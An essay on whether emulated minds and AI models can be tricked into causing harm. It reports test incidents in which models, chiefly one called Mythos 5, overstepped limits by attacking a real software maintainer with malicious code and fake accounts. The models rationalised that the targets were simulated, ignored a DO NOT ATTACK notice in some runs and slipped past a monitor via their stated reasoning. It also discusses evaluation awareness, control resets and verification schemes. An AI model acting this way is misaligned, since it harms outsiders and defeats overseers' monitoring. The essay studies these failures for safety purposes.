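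Opus 4.7 almost never raised the question of permission by itself. But when the investigators asked who had given permission, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the permission did not extend that far. Like the emulated translator, it lacked the fourth fact, that the harm was unauthorised, but it could already have worked that out.

### A software maintainer taken for a character

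Mythos 5 did something similar in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. UK AISI ran one hacking exercise 122 times with several models in July 2026 and counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) traces that model's actions to nine of its 43 runs. In the worst run, it sent malicious code to the maintainer of a public software project and created fake accounts to press for the code to be accepted. The incident caused no real harm to anyone, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

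This time the testers had deliberately switched the internet on, but Mythos 5 still referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", so it seems to have invented much of the fiction itself. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute could not at first tell "when the agent understood it was taking real world action".

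In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack in a simulation. During long tasks, a model periodically continues from a summary of its earlier work. They added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When asked directly after about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 additions. When the summary also contained a DO NOT ATTACK section, it still continued in 3 of 25 replays.

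Other models showed the same gap to a lesser degree. Six of the seven that Järviniemi and colleagues tested, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that doing so would harm real people. When questioned about the maintainer, Mythos 5 gave more bad arguments than any other model. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although a human who used such assistants would have the same file. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary confusion would presumably have produced some mistakes in the other direction.

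A single line had worked in Anthropic's replays, so it is puzzling that 16 pieces of information failed here. The line came just before the model acted, whereas the 16 pieces were part of a long summary that partly contradicted them. A fact may have little effect on a mind unless it arrives at the right moment and nothing nearby gives the mind a reason to dismiss it.

### Why Anthropic changed its account

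In July, Anthropic had judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a fault in the models' conduct. It wrote that false information about the internet had led the models, "arguably reasonably", to mistake real systems for simulated ones.

Critics soon objected that Anthropic was relying on the models' own accounts of what they believed. They argued that a model under pressure to finish a task may adopt whatever belief lets it continue, and that its written reasoning cannot rule this out. They asked whether Anthropic had tried inserting contrary statements or examining the models' internal activity. They also objected that three models in three different situations could not show that newer models behave better.

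Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) named two faults in the models, "motivated reasoning" and recklessness, but still put part of the blame on how the test was set up. The September analysis then reported tests of the kind the critics had asked for, and found that the models' reasoning had leaned towards calling the internet simulated. Anthropic admitted that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed".

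The later account is better supported, but the first had some basis. The three models Anthropic studied in depth generally held back when a statement left them no room for doubt, so the false picture was evidently part of why they continued. Anthropic now advises testers to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that the model has no access, because an instruction still applies if the model turns out to have access.

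METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate the four incidents with wide access to transcripts and staff. UK AISI is sharing its own records with METR too. No report on either investigation appears to have come out by early December 2026. METR has since published other work on Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of a company document from August without wider access, and METR (2026) summarised a study of how well a newer model does AI research.

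### From models to emulated people

Companies make these models by training them on huge amounts of text and then rewarding them for completing tasks, not by copying a person, so the incidents don't show how a person's conscience would respond. The fading of reminders may be peculiar to systems that continue from their own written record. Most people would remember an order to stop for longer than three steps. People also hesitated to shock a woman they correctly knew to be virtual, while Mythos 5 hardly hesitated to harm real people it wrongly called simulated. But Mythos 5 never saw a face or heard a scream, and it had been instructed to attack something.

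However, one likely cause of the mistake would also apply to emulations. Anthropic suspects that its models tend to conclude they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in one. In a small share of training episodes, about 0.025 percent for Mythos 5, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by claiming, correctly, that its surroundings were fake. An emulation used to virtual offices and staged scenes might also tend to assume that its surroundings are simulated.

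A controller might also select for this fault unintentionally. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, but only one practised on impossible tasks where the only rewarded response was to accept failure. The company released the other version, largely because employees found it more usable. It now calls leaving out that practice a mistake, and the omission probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. An employer that chose people to emulate by how much work they finished could easily favour those who explain obstacles away.

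Hanson expects emulations who suspect they are in a simulation to be especially loyal and reliable, but only some of the results fit this. Mythos 5 thought it was in a hacking exercise and attacked. Newer Claude models more often suspected that their conduct was being tested, which generally led them not to attack. In 100 invented scenarios that Järviniemi and colleagues used, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, compared with 1 percent for Opus 5 and none for Opus 5.5. Better training may explain some of that improvement, but nobody yet knows how much. An emulation's behaviour might likewise depend on what it thought a simulation was for, which its controller could influence.

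The false belief also misled a monitor meant to catch dangerous behaviour. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged about 1 percent of the actions when it was given Mythos 5's reasoning along with them, and about half when it was not given the reasoning. An emulation that calmly explained it was taking part in an exercise might reassure a human inspector in the same way.

The models were deceived by accident, and most of the evidence they needed to tell that the internet was real was in front of them. Nobody had removed the genuine certificates, renamed the real company or prepared a story to answer the models' doubts. A deliberate controller could combine a false statement with a carefully edited feed, and the result would not have to be perfectly convincing if the worker was looking for a reason to continue. But a worker who caught the controller in one lie might stop trusting everything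 else it said. These incidents cannot show how much that would matter, because nobody was deliberately lying to the models.

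## An emulated transport planner: what could be hidden and what the work gives away

Anthropic misled its models by accident. Suppose instead that a government sets out to deceive one worker and controls everything that worker sees. The government is rounding up a religious minority and taking its members by rail to a camp, where it kills most of them on arrival. To plan the trains, it runs an emulation of an experienced railway timetabler, a decent person who would refuse at once if the government described the work honestly.

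Three trains run each week, each carrying 2,000 people in 25 goods wagons. The planner sits in a virtual office and receives one request at a time. For every train it has to find an engine, a crew, a path through the ordinary traffic and a slot for unloading.

### Three cover stories

The government could hide the wagons' contents from the emulated planner. The request would give a train number, two stations, a length, a weight and some times, with a code for the cargo. Planners don't need to know what a train carries to fit it between two expresses. The emulation would know that it was scheduling a real train but would have no reason to think about people.

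Relabelling would let the government mention the passengers. It could call them families who had accepted new homes after a flood. The planner would know that real people were on the trains and that its work took them to their destination, but it would think it was helping them.

The government might do better with a crueller label, such as telling the planner that the wagons held pigs. That would explain why some of the load died in hot weather, why nothing came back and why the wagons needed washing, and the planner would no longer know that any person was involved.

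Finally, the government could claim that the trains weren't real and that it was testing scheduling software on records from a deportation long ago. It could then leave the names, the ages and the camp in the records. The table shows which of the five facts that refusal may depend on would remain under each story.

| Fact | Contents withheld | Relabelled as resettlement | Declared a test |
|---|---|---|---|
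| A real person is affected | Lost | Survives | Lost |
| The effect is serious harm | Lost | Lost | Would be true if the trains were real |
| The planner's work contributes | Knows only that it moves a train | Knows only that it moves the people | Would be true if the trains were real |
| The harm is wrongful | Lost | Lost | Would be true if the trains were real |
| Refusing is possible and would matter | Possible, but no reason to | Possible, but no reason to | Possible, but seems pointless |

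Telling the planner that the trains are a test takes the least editing, but it is also the easiest lie to expose. The planner could learn everything from a single message in which a real driver asks what to do about the crying in wagon nine. If the government had only withheld what the trains carried, the same message would reveal that people were on board, but the planner would still have to find out where they were going and why.

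Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game* (1985) centers on this kind of deception. Ender, a gifted boy, fights what he believes are simulated battles against an alien fleet and destroys the aliens' planet in the last one. His commanders then tell him the battles were real. In a passage that SparkNotes reprints, Colonel Graff explains that they needed a commander with enough empathy to understand the enemy, but that "somebody with that much compassion could never be the killer we needed".

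Kessel (2004), in *Creating the Innocent Killer*, objects that the game hid less than it seems to, because even if the battles had been practice, Ender and his commanders all knew what he was practising for. The government would face the same problem if it called its trains an exercise. Planning imaginary deportations prepares the planner to plan real ones, and a decent person might refuse the exercise too. It would be safer for the government to tell the planner that the trains ran long ago.

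Kessel also complains that real people do not commit genocide by accident, and that Card rigged the plot to keep Ender innocent. Emulation could make such an accident possible for the planner, but the government would know exactly what it was doing. One of Ender's commanders admits the same of his own side when he tells the boy, "We aimed you. We're responsible."

### What a timetable has to contain

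The Holocaust Chronicle's *1943* describes a timetable order from August 1942. A "Resettlement Special Train" of 25 freight wagons was to leave Łuków in Poland at 10:44 a.m. and reach Treblinka at 2:52 p.m. By the time it left empty at 5:22, the SS had gassed 2,500 people. According to EHRI's *Raul Hilberg*, a summary of the historian's interview with Claude Lanzmann, the railway did not classify such orders as secret.

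A planner who knew nothing else would learn little from that page. Two and a half hours is a reasonable time to unload 25 wagons of almost anything. The German railway officials also had bills and colleagues to learn from, and a good idea of what was happening to the Jews. But an emulated planner would handle many trains, and some of the figures would look odder as they accumulated.

**The weight** is one of them. A planner needs it to choose an engine and work out how long the train takes to stop. Suppose the passengers, many of them children, weigh 55 kilograms on average. Then 2,000 people weigh 110 tonnes, or 4.4 tonnes per wagon, which is very little for a goods wagon. The government could overstate the weight, which would waste some engine power, or say the wagons held something bulky and light.

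**The places** are harder to disguise. The government could replace station names with codes, but the planner needs to know the gradients, junctions and running times, and an experienced timetabler might recognise a familiar line from those. The trains' starting points, the main stations of six large cities, would also be unusual for pigs.

The deadlines may come with strange conditions, for example that the train must leave before dawn and never wait beside a passenger train. Perishable cargo would explain the hurry, but not why the train must avoid being seen.

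**The running total** of passengers is probably the worst problem for the resettlement story. After 26 weeks, the trains would have taken 156,000 people to one small station. If each person needed half a kilogram of dry food a day, the station would need 78 tonnes, or about four wagonloads, every day. A planner who also handled the station's other traffic would see no food arriving. People at Oak Ridge noticed that full wagons came in and empty ones left but could not tell what that meant, whereas an emulated planner could calculate the missing food from the passenger numbers. The government would have to give the station's other traffic to a different planner or invent food trains, which would take up space on the line that real trains could have used.

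The planner also needs **feedback on its mistakes**. If one of its trains stands in a siding for nine hours in July and 140 people die, the government can say nothing if it doesn't care, but if it does, perhaps because the bodies delay the unloading, it has to tell the planner something, such as "load losses of 7 percent, avoid daytime stops". The German railways produced similar paperwork. According to an interview passage from Facing History & Ourselves, 5 to 10 percent of prisoners died on the way, and the railway might send an additional bill for damage or exceptional filth in the wagons. A clerk who saw only the bill could have wondered who the passengers were and why they had no toilets.

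The government could remove nearly all these clues by turning the job into a puzzle about units, nodes and time windows. But ordinary software can solve many such puzzles. The reason to use an emulated timetabler is that it knows what goes wrong on a real line in the snow, and it can't use that knowledge unless it knows a good deal about the line and the train.

### Jobs that show more of the victim

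A timetabler works with loads and times, but other workers in the same programme would have to see much more of the people it was meant to destroy.

| Task | What the worker has to see | A cover story that might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | A specification and test data, which the controller can invent | An address-matching tool for deliveries |
| Scheduling trains | Loads, places and times | Livestock |
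| Sorting surveillance | Faces, voices and private messages | A fraud inquiry |
| Choosing targets | Where people are and what they are doing | A military exercise |
| Interrogation | A person who answers back | Role-play with an actor |

Code reveals the least about its purpose. A program that finds every household on the government's list has to match names, allow for spelling mistakes and return an address, and so does a program for delivering parcels. But when the first program fails on real records, the quickest way to fix it is to look at the names it got wrong, and a programmer might notice that they all belong to the same minority.

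Someone sorting surveillance messages has to understand them well enough to pick out the important ones. If a mother writes to tell her sister where the children are hiding, that is exactly the message the government wants, so it has to let the worker read it. A worker who read such a letter would be unlikely to believe the "fraud inquiry" label that the emulated translator accepted.

What a worker choosing targets sees depends partly on the controller's scruples. A controller that wants to spare bystanders has to show the worker who is nearby, but one that doesn't mind killing them can reduce the target to coordinates and a time. The most ruthless controllers would therefore have the least information to hide from the worker.

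Interrogation is the hardest task to disguise. The prisoner can tell the interrogator what day it is, what the soldiers did and who is missing. Participants in the virtual shock experiments were much more willing to go on before the woman protested, but the controller can't mute a prisoner the interrogator has to question. The controller could rewrite the prisoner's answers, but this might remove the one detail the interrogator needed, and the next question, based on the altered answer, would make no sense to the prisoner. It would be simpler to tell the interrogator that the prisoner is an actor, since actors are supposed to plead convincingly.

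An interrogator may also need empathy because, as Graff said, it helps to understand the person on the other side. If so, copying somebody callous would produce worse interrogations. A train planner can be excellent at the job without being interested in other people, so a government that found it hard to fool a decent planner might look for one who wouldn't mind knowing the truth.

### No home and no newspaper

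In other ways, the controller would have much more power than any past employer. Tesch's bookkeeper could open the firm's files, workers at Oak Ridge went to dances and wrote letters, and Google's engineers could read about their own company in the news. The planner has none of this. It hears no canteen rumours, has nobody to go home to and gets only the news the government gives it.

People who hope for revival as emulations already worry about this. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies or brains for the future, mentions the fear that your mind could be run on a system controlled by someone who doesn't have your best interests at heart. It suggests that this fear may be stronger in people who think the emulation would really be them.

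A controller could give the planner a false home as well as a false job. *Replication Ethics* (2017), a paper on the value of running copies of the same mind, describes a hypothetical environment rich enough that an emulated person seems to live among many other people. It also proposes drawing every chance event from one list prepared in advance, so that each copy sees the same outcomes. The paper has no sinister purpose, but a dishonest controller could use the same method to ensure that two copies who met would remember the same weather and headlines.

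The controller could even choose what date to give the planner. *Lena* (2021), a short story by qntm, is written as an encyclopedia article about the first human brain scan that could run on a computer. The scan's users find that it works best when they tell it the year is 2033. If they give an earlier date, it becomes suspicious that its surroundings are so good, and if they give a much later one, it asks awkward questions about what has happened in the world. They learned this by trial and error, and a real controller could likewise test its cover stories on copies.

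### What the lies would cost

A good story on the first morning still has to hold up in the sixth month. Suppose the planner has learned ten things about its work, and any two of them might conflict. The number of pairs is:

10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45

A hundred statements make 4,950 pairs. Most of those pairs could never conflict, and no worker would check them all. But somebody has to keep the invented statements consistent, which isn't necessary with true ones.

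Real events could also break the illusion that the work is only a test. The Scholar's Stage post *A Few Thoughts on Ender's Game* calls the novel's ending absurd, because real soldiers would never follow a distant commander's orders exactly enough to keep up the illusion of a game. Railways don't run exactly to plan either, because drivers fall ill, points freeze and lorries get stuck on level crossings. The government could pass these off as part of the test, since a well-designed test would include some mishaps. It would have more trouble if a driver abandoned a train at a junction and refused to say why, and another did the same a week later.

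A deceived planner would also make worse decisions. If it thought the passengers were families moving to new homes, it would give them meal stops, toilets and a daytime arrival, and the government would have to keep overruling it without giving the real reason. If it thought the trains were imaginary, it might take risks. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI models can tell they are being tested, notes that models may behave badly when they detect that their actions in a simulation have no consequences. An emulated planner might likewise send two trains towards each other on a single track to see whether the software would detect the conflict.

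The government could avoid some of these problems by replacing the planner before it learned too much. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes groups of emulations in which each copy works for a short time and is then deleted and replaced by a fresh copy of the same saved state, to stop the copies' values from drifting apart. He assumes that the copies consent to deletion because they share the group's aims. He thinks they could staff an entire army, bureaucracy and police force, and that a government could use them to protect a liberal constitution or to make a tyranny permanent. The method would also work on a deceived planner that had not consented, because a planner restarted every morning would never see the running total.

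The planner would also never get better at its job, because a copy that begins each day from the same state can't remember which junction jams when it rains. Hanson, replying in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, argues that relying on brief copies of one mind could greatly reduce innovation. Copies that adapt to different tasks may be impossible to merge again, and the copy that is best on average may be much worse than a specialist at any particular task. The government could let each copy leave notes for the next one, but a copy could also note that nobody ever seems to come back from a certain place, so the government would have to censor the notes as well.

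### How sure should the planner be?

These clues would rarely prove anything, so the planner needs some way to decide when a suspicion is strong enough. Let *p* be the probability that a task does real harm. Let *C* be the cost of refusing a task that turns out to be harmless, and *H* the harm done by complying with one that isn't. Refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, and complying has an expected cost of *p* × *H*. The planner should therefore refuse when:

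*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*)

If *C* is 1 and *H* is 1,000, the threshold is 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1 percent, so the planner should refuse even if it is 99 percent sure that the train is innocent.

Suppose the planner initially believes that 1 in 10,000 freight jobs hides something terrible. It then reads a driver's message asking for drinking water for a load of machine parts. If such a message is 50 times as likely when the train carries prisoners, the chance of harm rises to about 1 in 200. A request to leave before dawn might be only twice as likely when the train carries prisoners, so it would be weaker evidence.

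| What the planner has seen | Probability of real harm | What the rule says |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 0.01% | Continue |
| One clue twice as likely under harm | 0.02% | Continue |
| Three such clues, independent of one another | 0.08% | Continue |
| Four such clues, independent of one another | 0.16% | Refuse |
| One clue 50 times as likely under harm | 0.5% | Refuse |

Four weak clues are enough to justify refusing if they don't all have the same innocent explanation. But if the government restarts the planner every day and each copy sees only one clue, no copy has a good enough reason to refuse. For the controller, this is a stronger argument for resetting workers than any worry about their loyalty.

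The government could also change the other numbers. If it told the planner that hospital supplies depended on the same timetable, *C* might rise from 1 to 100, which would raise the threshold to about 9 percent. It could get the same result by truthfully telling the planner that another copy would almost certainly do the job instead. If refusing has only a 1 percent chance of preventing the harm, the planner should count only 10 of the 1,000 units of harm, which also puts the threshold at about 9 percent. In either case, the planner would carry on after reading the message about the water. But it would be wrong to discount the harm this way if all the copies saw the same message and were going to make the same decision, since their refusals together might stop the trains for some time.

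Under this rule, when the probability of harm is 0.5 percent, about 199 of every 200 refusals stop harmless work. And 1,000 is surely too low a value for *H* when the harm is the murder of 2,000 people and refusing would only delay a delivery. If *H* is 100,000, the threshold falls to 0.001 percent, which is below the planner's starting estimate, so it should refuse every job before seeing any clue. It could reasonably start with a lower estimate for an employer it had reason to trust. Otherwise it would need a less disruptive option than refusing, such as holding the train until somebody answered a question.

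### When most alarming scenes are tests

Shulman also suggests testing copies' loyalties with staged situations, psychological tests and direct inspection of the software. The government could show the planner an invented order that openly mentions deportees and see whether it objects. This would identify copies likely to cause trouble, but it would also give every later copy that knew about the tests a reason to doubt what it saw.

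Suppose 990 of every 1,000 alarming scenes are tests. The other 1 percent are real, which is ten times the original threshold, so the rule still requires the planner to refuse. If 9,999 of every 10,000 are tests, only 0.01 percent are real, and the rule requires it to continue. A government that wanted the planner to continue would need to stage more than a thousand tests for every real scene. Staging 9,999 ten-minute tests would take about ten weeks with one emulation, or a single morning with a few hundred copies. The government might not even need to stage them, because a freshly restored copy can't remember how many tests there have been and may have to rely on what the government tells it.

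However, this calculation assumes that refusing a test does as much harm as refusing real, harmless work, which is doubtful. If the scene is invented, no real train is waiting and no customer loses anything. Suppose the harm to the rest of the world from refusing a test is only 0.001. The threshold then drops to about one in a million, a hundredth of the 0.01 percent chance that the scene is real. A planner who thinks an order is either a test or an atrocity should therefore refuse it, however many tests there are. Giving it many tests would make it comply only if it also thought the order might be genuine and innocent, or if it were afraid for itself. A copy that fails a loyalty test may never run again, and that could matter more to it than a tiny chance of harming strangers.

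Real minds may not follow the rule. Many people would treat a risk of half a percent as zero, and some would refuse out of unease without estimating anything, as Kauffman did with the footpaths in the desert. Most of the policemen at Józefów shot even though they were certain of the harm. Mythos 5 carried on even though its own lowered estimate of the chance that its target was real was still at least ten times the planner's original threshold. A controller would only have to keep the planner's suspicion below the level at which that particular person would stop, rather than below 0.1 percent.

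## Proposals for letting an emulation check what it is shown

The emulated planner had to estimate the chance that its trains carried prisoners because it couldn't check anything the government told it. In 2010 Shulman sketched a way for emulations to check what they see, though he had treaties in mind rather than workers. He imagined two governments that distrust each other, each with a staff copied from a different emulated mind. If they agreed to restrict a dangerous technology, teams with members from both sides could look for violations. The teams would run inside an open-source program that protected them from tampering, and could "jointly inspect sensory feeds to the system".

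### What joint inspection would take

Shulman gives the idea a single paragraph. For a team watching one laboratory, it would probably need these steps:

1. The two governments publish the protective program, so that engineers on both sides can search it for hidden ways of changing what an inspector sees.
2. Both sides confirm that the computer is running the published program, and guard the machine from then on.
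3. They install the laboratory's cameras together, because the program can't tell a true picture from a false one that arrives through the right cable.
4. Inspectors from both sides watch the same feed and examine how it reaches them.
5. Any inspector can warn the outside world without the others' permission. Shulman wants these messages to be short and public, so that nobody can hide a code in them.
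6. The program regularly returns the inspectors to an earlier saved state, so that they can't pass on the laboratory's other secrets.

Reading the published code would not be enough. The computer scientist Ken Thompson once built a back door into a compiler, the tool that turns readable code into something a machine can run, and the back door did not appear in the code. Colleagues copied the compiler and never found the back door, though they noticed that the compiler grew each time it compiled itself. *Perhaps it is more important to trust the people who wrote the software* concludes that every check relies on a tool that also needs checking, so people eventually have to trust somebody.

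Rival governments have good reason to insist on thorough checks. Each loses if its inspectors are fooled, and each has engineers and can threaten to leave the treaty. The planner has no comparable party acting for it. Joint inspection also protects the governments rather than the people they rule. Shulman's teams would observe and test every citizen, and two governments that wanted to get rid of the same minority could agree to show their inspectors the same lie. A team would protect the minority only if someone who cared about that minority had chosen some of the inspectors.

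The resets would stop the inspectors, like the planner, from adding up small clues, so someone outside would have to keep the inspectors' notes.

### Signed cameras and documents

A digital signature could show where a picture or document came from. A camera would hold a secret number, its private key, and use it to compute a signature for every picture. Anyone with the matching public key could check the signature, and changing a single pixel would make the check fail.

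If each station had such a camera, the government could no longer replace a picture of a crowded platform with one of pigs. It could still leave the picture out, unless the camera numbered its pictures so that a gap would show. It could also point the camera at a wall, or have an official sign a document that described the passengers as flood victims. A signature shows who signed something and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether it is true.

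The planner would also have to check the signature, and would normally use a computer to do it. The government supplies that computer and can make the screen show "valid" whatever the answer is. Doing the sum by hand would take far too long. One common kind of signature, RSA with a 2,048-bit key, uses numbers of 617 digits. Checking one usually takes 17 rounds, each with a multiplication and a division, and by the schoolroom method each of those takes about 617 × 617 single-digit steps:

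17 × 2 × 617 × 617 ≈ 13 million steps

At one step a second, that would take 150 days without a break. The planner would also be working on virtual paper, so the government could change the figures whenever the planner looked away.

Lukas Finnveden describes the same difficulty for language models in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*. He knows of no cryptographic scheme that a model could verify without outside tools, and if it uses tools, someone has to guarantee that nobody has tampered with them.

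### Old friends and other copies

The planner does have memories of life before the scan, which the government didn't supply. Suppose it had agreed on a password with its sister. The government could run another copy of the planner, trick that copy into revealing the password, and have an impostor use it. The copy could also coach the impostor on family jokes and childhood holidays.

A memorised public key would be safer, because the copies would know nothing worth stealing. The planner could pick a random number and ask its sister to sign it, so that an old message from her couldn't be reused. But a copy restored from the same backup and shown the same morning might well pick the same number. The government could then let one copy talk to the real sister about harmless work, record her answer and replay it to the copy that plans the deportations. The planner would also have to do the arithmetic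 to check the signature.

Richer contact with the outside world is harder to fake. In the discussion of *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, its author contrasts an AI that receives only filtered text with one that browses the internet freely. A company could easily forge an email from a well-known researcher, but faking a video call would take more work. This offers some reassurance to an emulation with a wide and varied life, but very little to one that spends all day in a virtual office.

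Copies of an emulation could expose a careless controller by comparing notes. If one copy plans the trains and another plans the station's food, they could discover that nobody is feeding the passengers. But unlike Google's managers, an emulation's controller could choose who met whom. The controller wouldn't even need to invent a false colleague, because it could have a copy work on real milk trains for a week and then let that copy describe the work truthfully.

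### Moving the check outside

All these checks depend on something the planner sees, hears or remembers, and the government can forge whatever the planner sees and hears. Better cryptography wouldn't change this. A person outside is in a much stronger position because the government doesn't control what she sees and hears. The sister may never be able to convince the planner that she is real, but she can find out whether there was a flood, and she will notice if the calls stop.

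Professional inspectors could do more. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes that an outside verifier capture all traffic between a data centre and the internet. The verifier would timestamp it and compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The operator would later have to answer questions about the traffic, and the hashes would make it hard to substitute a different record.

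That would catch only part of the deception. Someone could change "2,000 people" to "livestock" after the message entered the building but before it reached the planner. To detect this, an inspector would need a second record, taken where the feed enters the emulation, and the right to compare it with the first. *Application of Cryptographic Primitives in AI Accelerators* describes how a chip could prove to an outside verifier that it was running the agreed computation, such as sorting pictures of cats and dogs. Similar methods might one day prove that an emulation was running inside the published program, but an emulated brain would be a far larger computation to prove.

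Inspectors wouldn't have to look at everything. The government runs 78 trains in 26 weeks. If inspectors picked one job in a hundred at random and could always recognise a deportation, the chance that they would catch at least one is:

1 − 0.99⁷⁸ ≈ 54 percent

If they checked one in twenty, it would be 98 percent. Many trains might already have arrived by then, so such checks would be useful mainly for deterring a controller who had something to lose.

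Inspectors can be bribed or threatened too. A commenter in *Can AIs be shown their messages aren't tampered with* suggests spreading trust over several key holders, so that tampering would require a majority of them. Ideally, they would differ in language, religion or culture, making it hard for them to conspire. Some would also need to live abroad, because a government can pressure everyone within its borders.

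### A channel reserved for the truth

Developers of language models face a milder version of this problem today. They choose what a model reads and routinely test it on invented situations, so it has reason to doubt whatever they tell it. Finnveden worries that this will make honest bargaining impossible. For example, a developer might offer a future model something, perhaps computing time, in return for revealing goals the developer wouldn't like. If the model expects such offers to be fake, it has little reason to accept, even when the offer is real.

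Finnveden proposes that companies never lie to models about such deals or in any message containing a particular string of characters, the "honesty string". He also wants companies to compensate models that harm their own interests by helping, especially if somebody deceived them.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns this into a sample policy for an imaginary company called MAGMA. A pair of tags would mark the statements that MAGMA promises are not deceptive. Only designated administrators could use the tags, and MAGMA would filter them out of everything its customers typed. It would log each use, and a compliance officer would review the logs and publish a report every quarter. The policy has two exceptions. False statements may appear between the tags in the text a model first learns from, and MAGMA may test some models with tagged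 lies if it has trained them to expect this.

A model would still have to believe the policy was genuine. Both proposals suggest that a public promise might help, because people would discuss it online and later models would learn from that discussion, which would be hard to fake convincingly. An emulated person could remember the promise from before the scan. That memory is probably better evidence, though it wouldn't show whether the company had kept its word since.

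Forethought concedes that the company could spoof the tools a model would need to verify a tag. Finnveden adds that a determined deceiver could pause an AI each time it requested a web page and invent the page. An emulation wouldn't notice the pauses either.

The draft policy also allows honest mistakes, because it forbids only intentional deception. The people who ran Anthropic's hacking tests apparently believed that the models had no internet access, so they could have told the models this between honesty tags without breaking the policy.

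The controller's freedom to stay silent is a bigger problem for the planner. MAGMA promises not to lie between the tags, but it doesn't promise to answer questions there. Forethought wants the company to use the tags rarely, and says that their absence should not normally count as evidence of deception. If the planner asked for a tagged statement that nobody on its trains would be killed, the government could decline. The planner would learn nothing from the refusal, because the government would also decline if the train carried milk. Letting the controller decline is reasonable for making deals, which is what the proposals are for. To protect victims, a controller would have to be obliged to tell the emulation whom its work affects and how.

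Some commenters on *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* object that making promises to AI systems would give a manipulative system another way to influence people. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes bargaining with AI as still far outside mainstream opinion. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic undertakes to "tell Claude the things it needs to know about its situation" and hopes to find ways for Claude to trust the company "when it counts", but says it must weigh honesty against the need for artificial tests.

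### Why a decent controller might still deceive

The case for testing an emulation in faked situations is strong. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine an emulation called Emma, whose makers want to know whether she is dangerous. If she knows she is in a laboratory, she may behave well just to get out, so they convince her that she has escaped or been deployed, and give her apparent opportunities to copy herself or exterminate her enemies. After releasing her, they might want her to remain unsure whether she is still being tested, because the doubt would discourage her from misbehaving.

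Bradley and Saad think that testing an emulation by deceiving it plausibly wrongs it, since the deception is on a huge scale and mostly for other people's benefit. But releasing powerful emulations without testing them could kill many people. Finnveden suggests telling an AI that some of what it sees is false without saying which parts, which he thinks would keep most of the benefit of the tests. He would also tell some copies about the deception and let them object or negotiate. A human volunteer could agree to tests before the scan, when the controller doesn't yet control what the volunteer knows. That consent would be worth much more than consent from an emulation that its makers had already deceived.

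Secrecy can be legitimate too. A hospital shouldn't show a patient's name to an emulation that only needs a blood result, and a planner who schedules a prison van doesn't need to know which witness is inside. *Law-Following AI 3* suggests a compromise for two parties who worry that each other's AI agents will break the law. A neutral third party could inspect each side's agents and be bound to keep what it learns confidential. Such an inspector could read the hospital's full file and confirm that the work was harmless without giving the emulation any names.

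A weakness of confidential inspection is that the inspector may share the employer's view of what is harmless. A cleared inspector at Oak Ridge would have known about the bomb and very likely approved of it.

### A rule about where the work goes

A rule about false scenes may work better if it depends on what happens to the emulation's output. Banning all such scenes would end safety testing, and allowing them whenever the controller called something a test would permit the deportation trains. Under a rule based on output, the controller could stage any scene as long as nothing the emulation did reached anyone outside. Once the work had real effects, the controller could withhold names and other details but could not lie about whether people were affected or what would happen to them. It would also have to answer when the emulation asked.

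An outsider could enforce much of this without judging what the emulation believed. If the planner's timetable goes to a real railway, the planning is not an exercise. The rule would also have to cover later use, or the government could call the planning an exercise and run the trains a few days later. Inspectors would need to see the railway's orders as well as the computer's data traffic.

The rule should also limit how controllers stage tests, since many fake alarms would make an emulation less likely to act on a real one. Promising not to punish refusal during a test would help, provided an outsider could verify that the copies who refused were still running.

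It may be hard to make a controller obey the rules, because MAGMA's compliance officer would work for MAGMA and an emulation may have no right to go to court. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* suggests that a company sign contracts with people whom the AI trusts. They could sue if the company broke its side of the deal, so the AI wouldn't need legal rights of its own. The author now thinks most of the credibility would come from particular people's reputations for keeping promises, rather than from legal or cryptographic devices. The planner's sister could hold a contract that forbade concealed harm and gave inspectors access to the machine.

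Such a contract might restrain a company, but it would do little against a government that was murdering a minority and controlled the courts. Enforcement would then depend on parties beyond the government's reach, such as a rival state with its own inspectors or a foreign firm that held some of the keys needed to run the emulation. The future planner should insist on such outside enforcement before the scan, while still able to read a newspaper, consult a lawyer and refuse.
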